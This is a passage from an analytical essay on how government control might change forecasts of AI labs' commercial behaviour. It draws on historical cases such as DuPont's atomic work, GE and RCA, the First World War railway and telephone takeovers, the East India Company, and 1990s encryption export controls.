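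Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious security or political incident, war broke out over Taiwan, American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first, or Chinese companies moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, The Cairo Review predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before any change of ownership. This account relies heavily on official plans and slogans, which are better evidence of Beijing's current priorities than of what it would do in a crisis.

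The American and Chinese systems are becoming more alike from opposite directions, and each government may misread the other. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles override national security. American analysts often assume that the Chinese state already controls its labs in practice. If each government believes the other has nationalized its labs, each has a reason to tighten control over its own.

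### How state control changes a forecast

A forecast about a lab has to allow for the chance that someone else will make the decision. Let *s* be the probability that the state controls a lab's releases. The probability that the lab sells its best model within three months is then

*s* × P(sale if the state decides) + (1 − *s*) × P(sale if the lab decides).

A commercial model's forecast can fail even if the lab's motives never change, because a government may take control of the decision to sell. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 90% chance of a prompt sale if the lab keeps control, while officials would allow one only 30% of the time. If the chance of government control, *s*, is 10%, the overall chance of a prompt sale is 84%. It falls to 60% if *s* is 50%, and to 42% if *s* is 80%.

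An outsider would have trouble estimating *s*, because the share register would show nothing unusual and the companies might not be free to explain a delay. The cryptography pause lasted for weeks before the public heard of it, and the models the administration rejected are still secret.

Labs can also change their conduct before the state acts, because they expect it to. A lab that wants to avoid government control might make itself useful to officials or play down what its models can do. Lab leaders who describe AI as a decisive weapon instead strengthen the case for government control. Their statements are therefore somewhat more credible as evidence of what they believe, unless they hope for rules that would hurt their rivals more than their own labs.

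Some labs may invite state involvement. jhallard expects governments to favor a willing lab that is behind over a leading lab that resists, so a trailing company could gain chips and contracts by offering to cooperate. Other labs will try to shape the terms, as the companies that signed the White House accord did when they accepted oversight they would help design.

Fear of government control could also make labs more secretive. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic findings promptly, and a request to stop work followed. A lab that expects the same response next time has a reason to finish its research before telling the government, especially if the research might give it a lasting lead.

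## What happened to earlier companies whose technology became strategic

Several industries were already selling their products when governments decided that the technology mattered for national power. Their histories help test how well a company's commercial record predicts its later conduct. Each case below covers what the company's earlier conduct predicted, what changed when officials came to see the technology as strategic, who made the decision, and whether market incentives returned.

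### DuPont and the atomic monopoly

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run plutonium plants. DuPont had sold gunpowder in the First World War, and critics had accused it of profiteering, so its record suggested that it would charge a high price. In the Nuclear Museum's *Meet DuPont*, the physicist Herbert Anderson recalls that academics on the project suspected that big companies were always after profit. He told a DuPont executive that he bet the company would go into nuclear energy after the war.

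DuPont asked for its costs plus one dollar for its work on the Manhattan Project. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it also offered the government all the patents and promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from President Franklin Roosevelt, and the company was above all afraid of looking like a war profiteer again. A forecaster might have predicted the fee by considering DuPont's reputation as well as its past profits, but not from the profits alone. The government paid all the costs, so DuPont mainly gave up the time of engineers who could have been earning money elsewhere.

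DuPont kept its vow for about eight years. In 1950 Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company had agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant for another one-dollar fee and would again hand over its patents. DuPont broke its promise at the government's request, with no profit to explain the change.

After the war, there was no ordinary market for nuclear technology. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted in August, provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors. Section 11 of the act, *Public Law No. 585*, banned patents on inventions useful only for making this material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. The government owned the plants, and companies ran them as contractors. General Electric, for example, took over Hanford, the plutonium works that DuPont had built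 in Washington State. Westinghouse and Monsanto also entered reactor work after the war, and *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (2011) notes that companies often did so through projects to build nuclear submarines and aircraft.

Private ownership came back in stages. A 1954 law allowed companies to own production plants under license, and in 1964 Congress dropped the 18-year-old rule that the government held title to the nuclear material they used. The 1964 law kept the government's powers to regulate the material and control exports, according to a note in the U.S. Code, so companies still could not sell it freely.

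### General Electric and the British offer

In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating the sale of the Alexanderson alternator, a rotating machine that was then the best transmitter for long-distance radio. It had spent more than $1 million developing the machine. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, and then another $1 million toward the development costs. No American company could afford a comparable purchase, so General Electric had a strong commercial reason to sell.

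The US Navy feared that the sale would give Britain a monopoly over world radio. Stanford Hooper, a naval officer who led the opposition, later wrote in Radio Broadcast (1922) that once Marconi had put the machines into service, "no other radio company could catch up with them". Hooper believed that Marconi would have gained something like a decisive lead, though only in communications.

Hooper and Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's directors in New York on April 7 and 8. The directors said they owed it to their stockholders to recover the development costs. Bullard appealed to their patriotism and told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Woodrow Wilson was personally interested. The directors then voted to end the talks with Marconi. Accounts differ on who acted first. Howeth says Hooper heard about the negotiations and raised the alarm, while the Museum of Broadcast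 Communications' *E.F. W Alexanderson* says General Electric asked the Navy for its view.

General Electric now had an expensive machine and no buyer. Naval officers proposed that it start an American radio company, and offered to help obtain a government charter for a monopoly. The secretary of the Navy would not sign the agreement without consulting Congress and the cabinet, so General Electric went ahead without the charter. It bought the British shares in Marconi's American subsidiary and formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. Under RCA's rules, all directors had to be American citizens and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the stock. Bullard attended board meetings to represent the government.

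The Navy had kept the alternator out of British hands, but it could not control RCA, the company it had helped create. RCA soon put its own sales ahead of the Navy's wishes. In 1920 it refused to sell vacuum tubes, which newer radio equipment needed, to competing radio operators. Shipowners could have them only if they also took RCA's equipment or maintenance service. That December, 14 months after RCA's founding, Hooper complained to Young, by then its chairman, that several people at the company were determined to have a monopoly.

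In April 1919, General Electric's directors voted to turn down a sale worth several times what the alternator had cost to develop. A commercial model would not have predicted that vote, but it would have predicted most of what followed. General Electric received more than 2 million RCA shares and a privileged position as RCA's manufacturer. The officials who persuaded the directors to refuse the sale acted on a fear that proved exaggerated, since vacuum-tube transmitters and short waves made the alternator obsolete within about a decade.

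### Railways and telephones in the First World War

The American government took over the railways on December 28, 1917, almost nine months after entering the war. Traffic to the Atlantic ports had brought the network close to collapse, and Congress had authorized such a takeover in 1916. Burns, in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, stresses that the government rented the railways rather than taking title to them.

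U.S. Congress (1918) capped the annual rent the government paid each railway company at the company's average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government kept any income above that. A railway that had earned $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in those years could therefore receive at most $12 million a year however well it performed, so its owners lost the usual reason to compete for traffic. The law also barred companies from raising their dividends without the president's approval, and required the government to return the property to its owners in substantially as good repair as when it took control. Experienced railway managers stayed on as government employees, with instructions to put aside their loyalty to their own companies (Financial History, 2024).

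Military need played a smaller part in the telephone takeover. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) shows that Postmaster General Albert Burleson had called for public ownership since 1913. In the summer of 1918 he warned that spies or a strike could disrupt communications. Wilson promised to use the takeover power only if telegraph workers went on strike. They had called off their strike by the time he signed the law on July 16, but he ordered the takeover six days later.

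Janson and Yoo describe what followed as "more akin to a change in management, rather than a change in ownership". Even the management changed little. Employees still reported to the same officers, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. AT&T, the dominant company, kept its dividend of $8 a share while the government covered its taxes and bore the risk of losses. The president of the telegraph company Western Union had told AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, that the takeover was his "salvation", because the government could raise his rates. Burleson approved rate increases worth about $50 million and 34 mergers between competing telephone systems. The Treasury still had to pay the companies about $13 million to cover the shortfall.

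The telephone companies got their property back on July 31, 1919. Customers resented the higher rates, state regulators had lost their power to set them, and unions found the government a harder opponent than the companies. Under the law, government control was also due to end with the war. Railway owners were less eager to regain control because the wartime administration had allowed higher rates than their usual regulator, but they got it back on March 1, 1920. Market incentives returned in both industries, though Congress regulated the railways more closely and AT&T faced fewer competitors.

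### The East India Company

The East India Company gained the powers of a state. It began in 1600 as a joint-stock trading company with a royal charter and later built a private army, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Fall of the East India Company*. By 1856, the company or its allied rulers governed the entire Indian subcontinent south of the Himalayas. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* attributes this expansion to conquest and alliance.

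A forecast based on the company's first century of trade would have missed most of this. No single invention made the company strategic. Soldiers and territory gave it a new source of income in taxation, and a reason to seek more soldiers and territory. Its directors' conduct changed completely while they were still pursuing profit.

Parliament responded slowly, beginning to supervise the company's rule in the 1770s and ending its trading business in 1833. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* calls the company "a shadow of its former self" by 1853. In 1857 Indians rose against its rule, and its army suppressed them with great brutality. In 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India and the company's armed forces to the Crown. UK Parliament's *Government of India Act* records that the company already held its territories in trust for the Crown, so the transfer changed less than it seemed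 to. The company never returned to trade, and Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

The British state needed more than 80 years and a disaster to take full control of a company that was exercising state power. A government could act much faster against a lab, which has no army, and would have to if a lead of months could be decisive.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government wanted to limit what software companies sold but had no interest in owning them. Governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption until 1976, when two researchers published a method that let strangers exchange secret messages. Companies later wanted to build encryption into ordinary products, but American law classed it as a munition and restricted exports. The security agencies hoped to delay the spread of encryption abroad so they could keep reading foreign communications.

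The restrictions depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In 1994 the government normally refused export licenses for keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Each further bit doubles the work, so searching for a 60-bit key takes about a million times longer. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions with weaker encryption or none. Smaller companies often could not afford two versions, so American customers might get the weak one too.

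The companies obeyed the rules while campaigning against them alongside privacy groups and politicians from both parties. They argued that the controls cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. A 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and a 1999 study counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. The government took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in September 1999 it lifted almost all restrictions on exports of retail products.

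Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to oppose new limits on encryption, and the projected losses are uncertain. The number of foreign suppliers is stronger evidence, because it explains why a government that cared about secrecy would give up its controls. It also makes the companies' victory less encouraging for today's labs, because a lab can argue that foreigners already sell the same thing only while its lead is small. A lab whose lead looked decisive would lose its best argument against controls.

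### The cases side by side

| Case | What earlier conduct predicted | What changed | Who decided | Did market incentives return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and atomic energy | High fees and a postwar business | Work at cost, then a state monopoly | DuPont, under presidential pressure; then Congress | Partly, from 1954, under license |
| General Electric and radio | A sale to Marconi | No sale, and an American-owned radio company | The directors, under Navy pressure | Yes, within about a year |
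| Railways | Competition for traffic | Government operation for a fixed rent | The president, under a 1916 law | Yes, in 1920, with more regulation |
| Telephones | Private expansion | Government control through company managers | The president and Congress | Yes, in 1919, with fewer competitors |
| East India Company | Trade for profit | Territorial rule, then transfer to the Crown | The company, then Parliament | No |
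| Encryption software | The same product for every customer | Weaker versions for export | The government, against industry opposition | They never left |

In most of these cases, the company's earlier record predicted what it wanted better than what it did. AT&T still wanted higher rates under government control, and software companies still wanted foreign customers. DuPont's fee and General Electric's vote are the main exceptions. Both companies gave up money after a direct appeal from the highest level of government.

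### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

The table cannot show how likely a government is to intervene, because historians write mostly about companies that governments seized or pressured and seldom about those that governments left alone. Suppose officials called the technology of 100 companies strategic and took over 10 of those companies. If historians studied all 10 takeovers but only five of the other 90 companies, takeovers would make up 67% of the cases studied, when the true rate was 10%.

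Little happened to the companies that made computer chips when their technology became strategic. In the 1980s American officials feared that their armed forces would come to depend on Japanese chips. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped its bid for the American chipmaker Fairchild after cabinet members objected. That year 14 American companies formed a research consortium, Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half of its costs. Throughout, the companies kept competing for customers and answering to their shareholders. The government has since restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which was struggling. Nvidia, whose chips matter most for AI, remains an ordinary listed company with strict limits on whom it can supply.

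The cases are also less independent than they appear in the table. The railway, telephone and radio cases all occurred within a few years under President Wilson and involved many of the same officials. The Navy testified in favor of the telephone takeover while it was running the country's radio stations and seeking permanent control of them. Franklin Roosevelt, who called DuPont as president in 1942, had invited General Electric to confer about the Marconi sale in 1919, when he was a Navy official. These four cases may show more about how one generation of American leaders thought about industry than about how governments generally behave.

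War explains much, but not all, of what happened to these companies. It gave Wilson the legal power to take over the railways, and it made DuPont's executives receptive to an appeal to patriotism. But if war had been enough, the government would have taken over all its wartime industries at once. Janson and Yoo point out that it took control of radio on the day it entered the war but left the telephone companies in private hands for almost another 16 months. A bill for permanent government operation of the telephone system, introduced in January 1918, died in committee, while the temporary version passed the House that summer by 222 to 4. War made an existing proposal politically possible. The state monopoly on atomic energy, the Navy's pressure on General Electric and the controls on encryption all came or continued in peacetime, so a government does not need to be at war to act on a strategic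 fear.

None of these companies closely resembles a frontier lab, although each shares some features with one. DuPont had 122,000 stockholders in 1950, and General Electric's customer was a foreign rival of the company General Electric later created. The difference in size is smaller than it first appears. A 1918 document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* put the Bell telephone system's property at about $1.2 billion, or between 1% and 2% of annual American output. Anthropic's market value in late November 2026, around $1 trillion, was about 3% of annual output, though market value and the value of physical property are different measures.

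A bigger difference is that the railways had steady earnings, so Congress could base fair compensation on the previous three years. The same formula would give OpenAI nothing, because it has been losing money, and would miss most of Anthropic's value, which comes from profits that investors expect later. The 1918 law made an exception for railways whose past earnings were an unfair guide because of "undeveloped or abnormal conditions". Labs would normally fall under that exception, so a quick, friendly arrangement like AT&T's would be harder to reach.

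AI labs also face different foreign competition. General Electric could refuse one British buyer and keep its machine at home, while a lab that stopped selling to foreigners would still face Chinese labs a few months behind it. AI is closer to encryption in this respect. But frontier AI also depends on scarce chips and large data centers, which a government can find and control much as it controlled plutonium plants.

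### Control changes more often than ownership

Despite these weaknesses, it is fairly clear that governments changed who could buy or use a technology much more often than they took ownership of the companies. The United States never owned DuPont, General Electric, AT&T or the software companies, and it only rented the railways. It owned the atomic plants and materials but paid companies to run them. Of these companies, only the East India Company permanently lost its business to the state.

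The cases compared here are dramatic histories, which should overrepresent seizures. Even so, few of them involved one, which suggests that outright nationalization is rarer still among strategic companies as a whole. The comparison is weaker evidence of how often governments impose control, because it mostly leaves out companies that escaped both control and seizure.

Government control sometimes ended quickly and sometimes lasted for decades. The railway and telephone laws tied control to the war, and powerful groups wanted the telephones back in private hands. The atomic law set no end date, and controls on nuclear material continued after the state's monopoly on owning it ended. If a government imposed controls on a lab, the terms for ending them would therefore help predict whether the lab would return to its commercial conduct.

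These histories are better evidence about governments than about lab leaders who believe their own company might dominate the world. The Lucas critique also applies here, because DuPont and AT&T were responding to new orders and payments, not to a chance to rule. General Electric's directors heard that a lead in radio might be permanent, but the naval officers who believed this wanted the lead for their country. Only the East India Company could expect to hold power on that scale itself, and it stopped behaving like a trader.
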